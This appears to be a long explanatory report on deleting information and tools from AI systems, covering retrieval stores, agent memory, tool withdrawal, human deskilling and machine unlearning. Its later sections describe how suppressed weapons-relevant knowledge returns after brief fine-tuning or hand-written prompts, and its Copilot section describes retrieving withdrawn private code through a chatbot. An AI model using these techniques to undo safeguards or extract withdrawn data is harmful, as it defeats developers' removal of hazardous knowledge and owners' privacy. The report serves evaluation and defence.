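### When the model already knows

In most retrieval systems, passages affect the answer only through the model's input, so the effect of deleting one is hard to calculate. The calculation is simple for the nearest-neighbour language model, which Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Generalization through Memorization*, because its store changes the output directly.

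The store has one entry for every word in a collection of text. Each entry pairs the word with a vector that represents the text before it. When the model is about to write a word, the program compares the text so far with the stored vectors and picks out the nearest entries (1,024 of them in the original experiments). Every entry counts as a vote for its own word, and closer entries count for more. If entry i lies at distance dᵢ, its vote has the weight exp(−dᵢ), and the store's probability for a word y after the text x is

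p_store(y|x) = (total weight of the nearest entries whose word is y) / (total weight of all the nearest entries)

The program then mixes this with the model's own probability:

p(y|x) = λ p_store(y|x) + (1 − λ) p_model(y|x)

λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the store gets. Khandelwal and colleagues got the best results with λ = 0.25 when the store held the same kind of text as the training data, and with λ = 0.65 when it held a different kind.

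Suppose the model has written "The X200 fails because of its" and the next word should be "thermostat". The memo's entry has a weight of 0.8 because its wording is almost identical. A memo about another heater adds 0.01 for "thermostat", and entries for other words add 0.09. The store's probability for "thermostat", p_store, is therefore 0.81/0.9, or 0.9. After the company deletes the memo, the total weight is 0.1, of which 0.01 supports "thermostat", so p_store falls to 0.1.

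If the cause of the failures was never public, the model alone might give "thermostat" a probability of 0.05. With λ = 0.65, the combined probability is 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.6025 before the deletion and 0.65 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.0825 after it. But if newspapers had reported the fault and the model had trained on the reports, p_model might be 0.8. The table shows both cases, for each value of λ:

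| λ | p_model | p before deletion | p after deletion | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.6025 | 0.0825 | 100% |
| 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.8650 | 0.3450 | 66% |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.2625 | 0.0625 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.8250 | 0.6250 | 26% |

The last column compares each result with a system that never had the fact in its store or its weights, for which p_store would be 0.1 and p_model 0.05. For a given λ, the deletion lowers p by the same amount, but it can't change what the weights contribute. In the bottom row, "thermostat" is still more likely than all other words combined. That row is also realistic, because a low λ works best when the model has trained on text like that in the store.

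An operator can find out which case applies by disconnecting the store and asking the model the question. If it still answers correctly, deleting the document won't be enough.

### Keeping removable text out of the weights

In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) built a system in which p_model should be low for any text an owner might want back. They trained the weights only on text with little legal risk, such as court records, books out of copyright and permissively licensed code. They put copyrighted and private text in a nearest-neighbour store, where they could delete it one document at a time.

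Training on so little modern prose made the model worse at predicting news, email and recent books. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that a model is choosing between, so a lower figure is better. They compared SILO with Pythia, a model of similar size that other researchers had trained mostly on restricted text:

| Text | SILO without its store | SILO with its store | Pythia |
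|---|---|---|---|
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Books, mostly copyrighted | 19.3 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of all eight kinds tested | 19.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

On average, the store closed about 90% of the gap between SILO and Pythia, but results varied widely by subject. With the store, SILO beat Pythia on news and clinical notes, but on books the store closed only 28% of the gap. The comparison favours SILO, because Pythia had no store and improves when given one. When Min and colleagues used the more common method of placing passages in the model's input, the store closed only 27% of the average gap. Both methods made the model considerably slower.

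They then tested what would happen if an author withdrew their work, using the seven Harry Potter novels. For each novel, they measured how well SILO predicted its text with two stores. The first held the other six novels, and the second held none of the seven.

Average perplexity was 12.9 when the store included the other novels in the series, 16.5 when it did not, and 17.4 with no store. Removing those novels therefore eliminated most of the store's benefit. The rest came from other books, which the withdrawal was not meant to affect.

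This experiment measures how much the novels contributed, but it doesn't test whether deletion works, because the second store never contained them. For deletion, Min and colleagues rely on the design, in which an entry that is no longer in the store can't contribute to p_store. That guarantee doesn't cover quotations of the novels in other people's documents. It doesn't fully cover personal data either, because the researchers didn't filter personal details out of the training text, so a person's details might remain in the weights after their record is deleted from the store.

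The Limited Memory Language Model, a newer design introduced by Zhao and colleagues in 2025, applies the idea to single facts. They trained it to look facts up in a database instead of memorising them. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) checked whether deleted facts really disappear. They made 12,228 deletions across 13 databases, removing each fact under all its known names, then asked the model about each fact twice, once with the database connected and once without.

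With the database disconnected, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of cases, so the weights held almost nothing that a direct question could bring out. With it connected, the rate was 0.7% on the database that Zhao and colleagues released and 13.6% on databases that Raeesi and Roed filled with near-duplicates. For example, if someone deletes the entry for the capital of the United States but another entry still gives Washington, D.C. as the seat of its government, the model finds the second entry and answers correctly.

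A drawback of this design, at least in this version, is low accuracy. Even with nothing deleted, the model gave the exact answer only 33% to 46% of the time, depending on the database.

### Private code in Bing's cache

An operator can delete documents only from stores it controls. In August 2024, researchers at Lasso, an Israeli security company, found that Microsoft's Copilot chatbot (a separate product from GitHub's coding assistant) could show them code from one of Lasso's private GitHub repositories. The repository had briefly been public by mistake, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had saved its pages during that time. Copilot could still read the saved pages after Lasso made the repository private.

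Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) describes a search for other cases. The researchers used a public log of GitHub activity to list the organisations' repositories that had been public at any time in 2024. They tried to open each one, and took an error page as a sign that the owner had deleted it or made it private. Then they searched Bing for saved pages from the missing repositories and scanned the pages for passwords and similar secrets.

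The researchers recovered material from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations, among them Google, IBM and Microsoft. It included more than 300 keys and access tokens, and the names of over 100 internal software packages. An attacker can publish malicious software under one of these names, and the company's computers may install it by mistake.

Lasso (2025) says in a press release that it warned Microsoft in November 2024 and that Microsoft restricted public access to Bing's cache in January 2025. Microsoft rated the problem low severity and called the caching acceptable. It removed the links to saved pages from Bing's results and closed the web address that served them, but it did not cut Copilot off from the cache. On 14 January 2025, Lasso's researchers asked Copilot about a hacking tool that GitHub had removed after Microsoft sued the tool's makers, and Copilot returned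 code from it.

Lasso sells protection against this kind of leak, so it had a reason to make the problem look large. It found 20,580 repositories in Bing's cache but doesn't say how many of them it also retrieved through Copilot. Some owners may have deleted old projects that contained nothing secret. The test after Microsoft's fix covered only one repository. TechSpot's *Chatbots are surfacing data from GitHub repositories that are set to private* reports that Amazon denied being affected. Still, Lasso's own code and the hacking tool show that a page can remain readable after its owner has withdrawn it and the search engine has hidden its copy.

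Lasso advised the affected organisations to cancel or replace any exposed keys. This works even if some copies are never found, because a cancelled key no longer grants access. Source code and confidential memos can't be cancelled this way, because a copy is just as useful to a reader after the owner withdraws the original.

### Summaries in an agent's memory

Agents that work with the same person for months save past conversations in a store of their own, and many also write summaries to avoid searching through everything again. *Amnesia by Design, Memory By Necessity* (2026) points out that deleting a file and its index entry are standard database operations, whereas removing what a summary took from the file means repairing the summary. It measures what remains as the mutual information between the deleted item and the system's state afterwards, which is zero only if the state reveals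 nothing about the item.

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, tested how often a deleted secret can be recovered from a summary. They told an agent an invented code, had the system copy its records into a summary, and deleted the original message. When they asked for the code, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave it correctly in 136 of 200 cases. Agents that had never received the code gave it correctly in none of 200. When the researchers also deleted the summary and rebuilt it from the remaining records, recovery fell to zero.

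The first result isn't surprising, because the summary in this test was a word-for-word copy. In another version, the memory held only the three parts of the code in separate records, along with a rule for joining them. Three small models still gave the complete code in 62% to 99% of cases. When the researchers left out one part, no model produced the complete code, though most answers revealed the other two.

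Saleh and colleagues also found that a careless test can miss a leak. With one set of instructions, two of the models scored zero even though about three quarters of their replies contained the secret, because the scoring program didn't recognise the format of their answers.

### Facts that can be worked out again

Deleting the message and every summary of it may still leave enough information to infer the secret. For example, a user might ask an assistant to forget that their employer hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. One saved conversation mentions the contract with the firm, another names the firm's owner, a third names her husband, and a staff list gives his job. None of them states the secret, but anyone who reads all four can work it out.

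In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets of this kind into long invented conversations and tested five memory designs with four language models. They deleted the message that stated each secret and everything the system had derived from it. They then gave the model the surviving clues and had it pick the secret from four options or decline to answer. It picked correctly in 85% to 99% of cases, and in none after the clues were removed too.

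Next, the researchers let the model choose ten more messages to delete from twenty that a search had suggested. The secret was still recoverable in 39% to 76% of cases, although deleting three well-chosen messages would have been enough for a typical secret. The search mostly suggested messages worded like the user's request and missed clues that mentioned the same people in other contexts. In one of the designs, the assistant found the secret through its own search in only about 10% of cases after this clean-up, but the model succeeded in more than 40% when the researchers gave it the surviving clues. An operator who checked the deletion by questioning the assistant would therefore have thought it far more successful than it was.

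The researchers deliberately surrounded each secret with about eight clues, so these percentages don't show how often a real user's secret would survive. The first deletion did remove everything the deleted message had contributed, since the assistant could have worked out the secret just as well if the user had never mentioned it but had held all the other conversations. That may satisfy a publisher who wants a book removed, but a user who wants a secret forgotten cares whether the assistant can still find it out.

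Saved images can also reveal deleted facts. In *MemLeak*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested assistants that store both text and images. Direct questions recovered a fact less than 1% of the time when the assistant had actually deleted its text, compared with 17% for a system that kept the whole conversation and was only told to forget. But related text that the user had kept revealed 18.3% of deleted facts, and images saved for other purposes revealed 12.0%. In one case, a model inferred a deleted preference for warm-water diving from pictures that included a dive watch, a coral reef and a tropical coast.

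Wang and Zhang then had a model look through the remaining images and delete any that seemed related to the deleted fact. This cut recovery from images to 2.0%, but also removed 21% of the images the users had meant to keep.

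## Taking away a tool after learning with it

A retrieval store supplies existing text, while other tools do work on request, such as adding up figures, searching chess moves or finding an object in a photograph. A system trained on enough of a tool's results can learn to predict them, and it keeps that ability after the tool is removed.

How well this works depends on what the tool adds. The complaints company might give its model three tools: a calculator that works out refunds from the price and the length of the delay, a courier's tracking service that reports where a parcel is, and a payment system that sends money. With enough worked examples, the model could learn to calculate refunds itself, because the price and the delay determine the answer. But it can't learn from training where this morning's parcel is, although it may produce a plausible guess, and it can't pay anybody without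 the payment system. *EnvACE* (2026), which trains agents to imagine a tool's reply before calling the tool, cautions that an imagined reply is only a prediction, so agents doing financial work should keep using the real tool.

Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool-to-Self* that the same tool can fall on either side of this line. They studied models that answer questions about images, which usually shrink a picture before processing it. If small print is still legible in the shrunken copy, a zoom tool only helps the model read what it already has. If shrinking has blurred the print away, the tool has to retrieve information from the original picture that the model never receives. To tell the cases apart, the researchers ran each tool on the shrunken picture. They called a question computation-bound if the tool still led to the right answer, and information-bound if it didn't.

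They then trained one model twice on the same questions, once with tools and once without, and tested both versions without tools. They compared the two on questions that the model had originally got wrong and a tool had corrected. Of the computation-bound questions, the version trained with tools could answer up to 19% that the other version could not, though this fell to 14% by the end of training. Of the information-bound questions, it was about 2%, which is within noise. When the researchers used sharper pictures, the model learned almost as much from the information-bound questions as from the computation-bound ones.

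### Game programs without search

The board game Go offers a clean test, because the rules and the board contain everything a player needs to know. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, a program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It learns as follows:

1. The network looks at a position, gives each legal move a probability, and estimates who will win.
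2. The search uses those numbers to explore promising lines of play, and produces a second, usually better set of probabilities.
3. The program chooses its move from the second set.
4. After the game, training adjusts the network so that its own probabilities come closer to those of the search, and its estimate closer to the actual result.

The last step lowers this loss:

Loss = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

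Here z is the result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's estimate of it. For each move a, πₐ is the search's probability and pₐ is the network's. The last term discourages large weights. DeepMind (2017), which built the program, says that it "becomes its own teacher". If the search gives a move 60% and the network gave it 10%, training raises the network's probability. The next search then starts from better guesses and finds better moves, which become the next targets.

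After 40 days of training, the complete program had an Elo rating of 5,185. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about three games in four. The network alone, playing whichever move it rated most probable, had a rating of 3,055, so it would almost never beat the complete program. Yet it was only 89 points behind AlphaGo Fan, which used search to defeat the European champion in 2015. The network started from random play, so it learned all of this skill from the moves the search selected and the results of its games.

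In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to train a network to play chess without the search that Stockfish, a leading chess engine, relies on. The network learned from Stockfish's stored results, as a student model does in distillation, and never used the search itself. The researchers took positions from 10 million online games, had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, and trained the network on 15.3 billion of these estimates. To play, the network rates every legal move and picks the best. Memory can't explain its play, because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before.

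The network reached a rating of 2,895 against people in online blitz (fast games), which is grandmaster level. Against other programs, its rating was 2,299, compared with 2,713 for its teacher, the version of Stockfish that produced the estimates. Of 10,000 chess puzzles, the network failed about 460 and its teacher about 20.

Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, two chess programs that learn in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. The table sets the tournament ratings beside those for Go, which are on a different scale:

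| Program | With search | Without search | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 5,185 | 3,055 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 2,470 | 1,992 | 478 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,858 | 2,418 | 440 |
| Stockfish, and the network trained on its estimates | 2,711 | 2,299 | 412 |

Even the smallest of these gaps is large. A player 412 points behind can expect to score about 9 points in 100 games.

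The chess network had trouble finishing games when several moves all seemed certain to win. It switched between plans and sometimes failed to win. The researchers therefore used Stockfish whenever the network gave each of its top five moves a more than 99% chance of winning, so the games behind its rating still involved some help from search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a newer Leela network as grandmaster-level without any search. But the paper's own match was a modest test, in which the network won five games against one person rated a little above 2,100, several hundred points below a grandmaster.

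### Multiplying without writing the steps

A language model can use its own writing as a tool. To multiply 12 by 34, it might write 48 + 360 and then 408, reading each intermediate result back as it goes. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained models to answer without writing these steps.

The researchers started with models that wrote out all their working. They then deleted the first few tokens of the working from the training examples and kept training as they deleted more, until each example had only a question and an answer. The working for multiplying two nine-digit numbers was 246 tokens long, so removing eight tokens per pass through the training data took about 31 passes. After this training, GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, got 99% of these multiplications right without writing out any working. The same model got none right when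 it was trained only on questions and answers from the start.

That second model supplies a never-had baseline, so it's possible to calculate the share removed. The researchers did the same with a set of school maths problems set in words:

| Task and model | With written steps | After gradual removal | Never trained with steps | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 100% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
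| School maths, GPT-2 Small | 41% | 30% | 13% | 39% |
| School maths, Mistral 7B | 68% | 51% | 38% | 57% |
| School maths, Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 31% | 28% | 93% |

Much of the difference between the tasks is probably because multiplication follows the same procedure every time, while each word problem needs its own steps. This doesn't explain why Phi-3 lost almost all of its gain from written steps while the much smaller GPT-2 kept more than half.

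The method also failed to remove all the written working from harder multiplication. GPT-2 Small still needed to write out some of its working for eleven-digit numbers, but it was right more than 70% of the time when it wrote out only part.

The pace of removal also mattered. On seven-digit numbers, deleting eight tokens per pass succeeded, but deleting sixteen failed. Even at the slower pace, accuracy dropped to zero at one point before it recovered. In two runs on nine-digit numbers with different random seeds but otherwise identical setups, one model learned the task and the other never recovered from such a drop.

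### Losing the tool during training and after it

Gradual removal works because training continues. Each time part of the tool is removed, the model makes mistakes, and training changes its weights until it makes fewer. When a supplier cuts off a tool that a finished model depends on, the weights don't change. Unless its owner trains it again, the model keeps only what it learned while it had the tool.

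Cui and colleagues compared several ways of withdrawing tools. In their main method, the training system refused a growing share of the model's tool calls over the first 500 of 600 training steps. After a refusal, the model had to write down what it expected the tool to return and continue from there. The system still ran the real tool, hidden from the model, and training rewarded guesses close to its output. By the end, the model could answer 42% of the computation-bound questions that its counterpart trained without tools could not. When the researchers cut off the tools all at once at step 250, the figure was 27%, even though the model had another 350 steps to adjust. Penalising tool calls instead of refusing them gave only 13%.

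A model trained by the gradual method needs continued access to the tool because its guesses are scored against the tool's output. Similarly, a student model that learns from its teacher's grades needs continued access to the teacher.

*SpatialCLI* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured what a model loses when its tools are taken away and it hasn't been prepared to work without them. The researchers gave Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that handles images and text, four tools for finding objects, tracing their outlines, measuring distance and judging orientation. One version learned only to use the tools. Another also trained on written accounts of what the tools had found, with the tools themselves left out. The researchers tested both versions on 516 multiple-choice questions.

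The share removed depends on which baseline is used. The original model scored 35.3% without tools. But a model that never had the tools could still have been trained on the task, and one that the researchers trained without tools reached 52.7%.

| Training | With tools | Without tools | Share removed, against the original model | Share removed, against training without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
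| Tool use only | 89.0% | 42.2% | 87% | 129% |
| Tool use and written accounts | 91.3% | 72.7% | 33% | 48% |

By the stricter comparison, the model that had learned only to use tools did worse after losing them than if it had never had them. Its training had taught it when to call a tool and how to use the result, which helped little once the tools were gone. The comparison is rough because the versions also differed in how they were trained. The test also favours the tools, because Zhou and colleagues chose and checked the questions using specialist vision models of the same kind as the tools.

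A high score without tools doesn't prove that a model has learned to do what the tools do. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image, and tested them with and without it at 21 points during training. They counted the answers the tool corrected separately from those it spoiled. For example, a model might answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without the tool. If the tool corrects ten of its wrong answers and spoils four of its right ones, its score rises to 66. Removing the tool then loses the ten corrected answers and restores the four spoiled ones, which returns the score to 60.

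In both models, most of the improvement during training also showed up with the tool switched off. Training mainly reduced how often using the tool spoiled an answer, and did little to improve the models' use of it to correct mistakes. Removing such a tool lowers performance only slightly, but that may be because practice on the questions would have taught the models as much without it. Ma and colleagues did not train a version without the tool to test this, but Cui and colleagues did, and found a fairly small difference between that version and ordinary tool training.

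### Agents that work around a missing tool

An agent that can build a replacement for a tool doesn't need to have learned the tool's results. If it loses its calculator but can still run code, it will write one line of Python and get the same answers.

*Collider-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce published analyses in particle physics, which normally requires Delphes, a program that simulates how a detector would record a collision. When the researchers disabled Delphes, strong agents noticed and, without being told to, wrote simplified detector models in Python. These models worked reasonably well for the simpler analyses, but the harder analyses depended more on details of the detector that a quick approximation leaves out.

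Engineers use Simulink to build and simulate models of machines and control systems. In *SimuVerity* (2026), an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 built such models in ten fields of engineering. On ten selected tasks, it scored 78.46 out of 100 with every tool available and 7.88 without the simulator, although it could still build, inspect and compile its models. Without the simulator, it delivered a finished model in only 53% of runs, down from 100%, and only a third of runs produced one that would execute. The researchers picked tasks on which the agent had done well, and some of those scores must have been lucky, so the selection exaggerates the fall somewhat, but luck can't explain a drop of 70 points.

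A simulator only does computation, so an agent could in principle replace it, as the physics agents replaced Delphes. In practice, the substitute has to be simple enough to write during the task and accurate enough to reveal the agent's mistakes.

Some tools are useful mainly for the information they provide. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) studied an agent that turns plain questions into database queries. Its tool helps build the query and also shows the agent how the database is organised. An added condition let the agent read that information but not use the tool. In some set-ups the agent did better this way than with the tool, even though simply removing it had made the tool seem indispensable. Withdrawing such a tool but leaving its documentation online may therefore remove very little of the agent's capability.

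A model that loses access to a search engine can't calculate the missing facts, so it can only fall back on what it remembers. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested agents without search tools on questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research. MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of them correctly within four attempts, compared with 73.0% when it could search. It already had this knowledge from its general training, so the 44.5% belongs to the baseline for a model that never had search. On new questions about obscure events of the previous 90 days, every agent scored below 2% without search.

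Training with a search tool can improve a model's use of its memory. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) found that after such training, a model answered more questions correctly without searching. But in *SSRL* (2025), training models to act as the search engine and answer their own queries from memory didn't help on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The same models did much better when they could consult a real source.

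A search tool that stays online but stops finding the right pages can reduce a model's accuracy more than removing the tool. LiveBrowseComp tested six models with a search engine stripped of every document that supported the correct answer, leaving irrelevant and misleading ones. The average score was 6.2%, against 26.1% with no search. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The agents kept looking for confirmation of answers they had remembered correctly, failed to find it, and gave a different answer.

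### People who lose a tool

People can also learn from a tool's results, or let the tool do the work and learn less. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, who practised maths problems and then sat an exam without help. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, one group practised with GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. A second used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only ordinary resources such as textbooks.

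Students with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group on the practice problems but 17% worse on the exam, which they took without the chatbot. If the control group's result is set to 100 on both, the GPT Base group fell from 148 to 83. The share of the gain removed would be (148 − 83)/(148 − 100), or about 135%. That figure is only a guide, because the practice problems and the exam were separate tests. The exam result alone is firmer evidence, because it compares the GPT Base group with students who never had the chatbot.

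PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that most students with GPT Base asked for the answer, and that the chatbot was right only 51% of the time. Some of the harm may have come from copying wrong answers, which a current model would seldom give. But students who copied correct answers would still miss the practice, and a more accurate chatbot could make skipping it more tempting.

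GPT Tutor avoided most of the harm, even though its users did even better during practice (127% above the control group), because they had to attempt the problems themselves. Similarly, Cui and colleagues' model kept more of its tools' abilities because the training made it guess a tool's output before correcting the guess.

The students were learning something new, so their main loss was the chance to acquire a skill. Most of the Italian developers who lost access to ChatGPT in 2023 had presumably learned to program before it existed. The best-known evidence on whether people can lose an established skill by relying on AI comes from medicine.

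*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland. Each had carried out more than 2,000 colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and they used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and in the three months after.

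Before they used the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, working without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the AI caused the fall, these doctors were worse at finding adenomas without it than they had been before they first used it.

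The study can't establish the cause because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But they didn't know the reason for more than a third of the examinations, so they couldn't fully check whether the two groups were equally likely to have adenomas. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination.

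Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that confirming the effect will take more studies. The doctors also knew when the AI was off, and they kept using it on other days. They may have paid less attention on the days without it, which they could correct quickly, or they may have become worse at spotting adenomas, which could take longer to reverse. To find out which, researchers would have to follow doctors for months after the AI was permanently removed.

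## Removing knowledge or skill from inside the weights

When a developer changes a model so that it stops answering questions on some subject, the model may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have the knowledge and not show it.

Developers may want to remove knowledge from a model because it has learned someone's private details, a book whose publisher objects, or facts that would help somebody make a weapon. The surest remedy is to delete the relevant documents from the training data and train a new model from scratch, because a document the model never saw can't have affected its weights. For a large model, retraining repeats most of the original expense, and the next deletion request may require doing it again. Unlearning is a cheaper substitute in which the developer trains the finished model a little further, so that it behaves as though it had never seen the documents.

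### How unlearning works

Most methods use a forget set, which contains text examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. Suppose the complaints company trained a model on its internal memos and now wants the model to forget that the X200 heater fails because of its thermostat. The forget set would be the memos about that fault, and the retain set would be a sample of everything else.

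Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compare three common methods. Gradient difference trains on both sets at once, in opposite directions:

L = −L_forget + L_retain

Both terms on the right are the loss on text used in distillation, applied to the two sets. Training lowers L, so it raises L_forget and keeps L_retain down. If the model gives "thermostat" a probability of 80% at the right point in a memo, that word adds −ln 0.8, or 0.22, to L_forget. It adds 4.6 once the probability has fallen to 1%, and 13.8 at one in a million. Further damage therefore keeps lowering L long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and developers have to limit that damage by weighting L_retain more heavily or stopping early.

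Entropy maximisation avoids this problem. It trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability on the forget set. Training can reach this target and then stay there.

Representation misdirection works inside the model. As a model reads, each layer turns each token into a list of numbers, its activation, which the next layer uses. This method changes the activations at chosen layers:

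L = Σ_forget ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α Σ_retain ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the activation for token t, and h₀(t) is the original model's activation for the same token. The developer picks a random direction u before training, and c sets how far to push the activations along it. The first sum moves the activations for all the forget text towards one meaningless point, so the later layers receive no useful information. The second sum keeps the activations for other text close to their original values, and α sets the weight of this term.

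These formulas all reward a change in the model's outputs or activations on certain texts, and none measures whether the fact is still stored. Training can produce that change in any way that works, and preventing the model from retrieving a fact may take a much smaller change to the weights than erasing it.

### Suppression and removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. Their example is the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. Imagine a history in which it was founded in 1949, and a model trained and then made to forget the date in that history. If unlearning really removes the date, the two models' weights should not differ in any predictable way, though they may differ by chance. In symbols:

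I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Y is the correct answer, θ is the weights after the original training, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, the measure that *Amnesia by Design* applies to an agent's memory.

Nobody can train many versions of a large model with different training histories, so researchers usually train the existing model further to test whether knowledge has been removed. If the knowledge is only blocked, a little training may restore all of it. If it is gone, the model has to learn each fact again, as slowly as a model that never had it.

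*Lost but not erased* (2026), a speech experiment, found that a model kept traces of its first language after training on a second, though nobody was trying to remove the first. The researchers trained the model on German for 8,400 updates and then switched it abruptly to French. When they later returned it to German, it reached 70% accuracy in fewer steps than models that had started with English or had never heard German. Replacing its earliest layers with those of a model that had never heard German removed most of this advantage, so much of what remained of the language was in those layers.

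Relearning speed means little without a comparison of this kind. Deeb and Roger point out that if a model recovers in 50 steps, we can't tell from that number alone whether its knowledge was hidden or gone. If the retraining text contains the answers, the model may have learned them again.

### What came back

Deeb and Roger designed a test that rules out the second problem:

1. They collected facts that don't give one another away, such as the years of events in the 20th century, and split them into five parts of 157.
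2. They used an unlearning method on all five parts.
3. They retrained the model on four of the parts.
4. They tested it on the fifth.

The 628 facts in step 3 don't help anyone work out the other 157. If the model correctly answers questions about those 157, the knowledge must have been in its weights all along.

"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tested gradient difference, representation misdirection and training on wrong answers, mainly with Llama 3 8B. The paper limited the unlearning so that the model's score on material it should remember fell by no more than 5%. It then retrained the model on four of five parts of the facts it was meant to forget and tested it on the fifth. For facts learned in the model's original training, accuracy on the fifth part recovered to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining.

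That ratio slightly overstates what survived, because random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 70%, the unlearned one would have recovered to 61.6%. The share of above-chance accuracy removed would then be (70 − 61.6)/(70 − 25), or about 19%.

Deeb and Roger checked that their test could detect hidden knowledge by building a model certain to contain some. They taught it random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, although the layers that held them had not changed. Retraining on some of the birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

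Birthdays gave a different result in the main experiment, where the researchers taught them by fine-tuning the whole model shortly before the unlearning. The recovery rate was below 35% after unlearning by gradient difference or by training on wrong answers. Facts added late may be shallower and easier to remove than knowledge from the original training. An unlearning method that passes a test on freshly taught facts may therefore fail on the knowledge that developers want to remove.

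A method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might pass the test without removing anything. The test also can't measure a skill such as programming, because no one can divide programming into parts that don't help with one another.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared more methods. They made 65 unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B using eight methods, and tried to bring the knowledge back in 11 ways. Five of these changed only the prompt, and six altered the model's weights or activations. They measured knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to weapons. The table gives the original model and four of the eight methods:

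| Model | WMDP after unlearning | After the best prompt | After the best alteration | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

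Representation rerouting had the best balance of forgetting and general usefulness. On ordinary questions, it removed 98% of what the model knew beyond guessing, but the share removed fell to 11% after the most effective alteration. The fine-tuning tests used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step restored more than 25 percentage points. Only Tamper Attack Resistance held up well, but it left the model barely able to write fluently.

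Random guessing may be too low a baseline here. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test. A model with no training in the subject could learn to do this, and one that scores 25% after unlearning may be failing to process the questions rather than lacking the knowledge to answer them. With 46% as the baseline, representation rerouting still removed only 20% after the alteration.

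These results matter most for published weights, which anyone can retrain. Users of a hosted model can normally change only the prompt, unless the provider sells fine-tuning. In these tests, no prompt brought the best version of any of the eight methods above 39%. Deeb and Roger accept that making knowledge hard enough to reach may sometimes be sufficient. They add that researchers tend to overestimate how well a model resists prompts. For example, representation misdirection withstood many automated attempts before people got past it with prompts they wrote by hand.

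### Why relearning is fast

A model's activations vary in thousands of directions, but a few account for most of the variation, and nearly all texts on a subject share them. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning mostly moves activations along these dominant directions. Retraining on related text moves the activations back, which restores access to many facts at once, including some the text never mentions.

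Their simplified theory gives the share of the change in direction k that T steps of retraining undo:

Share undone ≈ 1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

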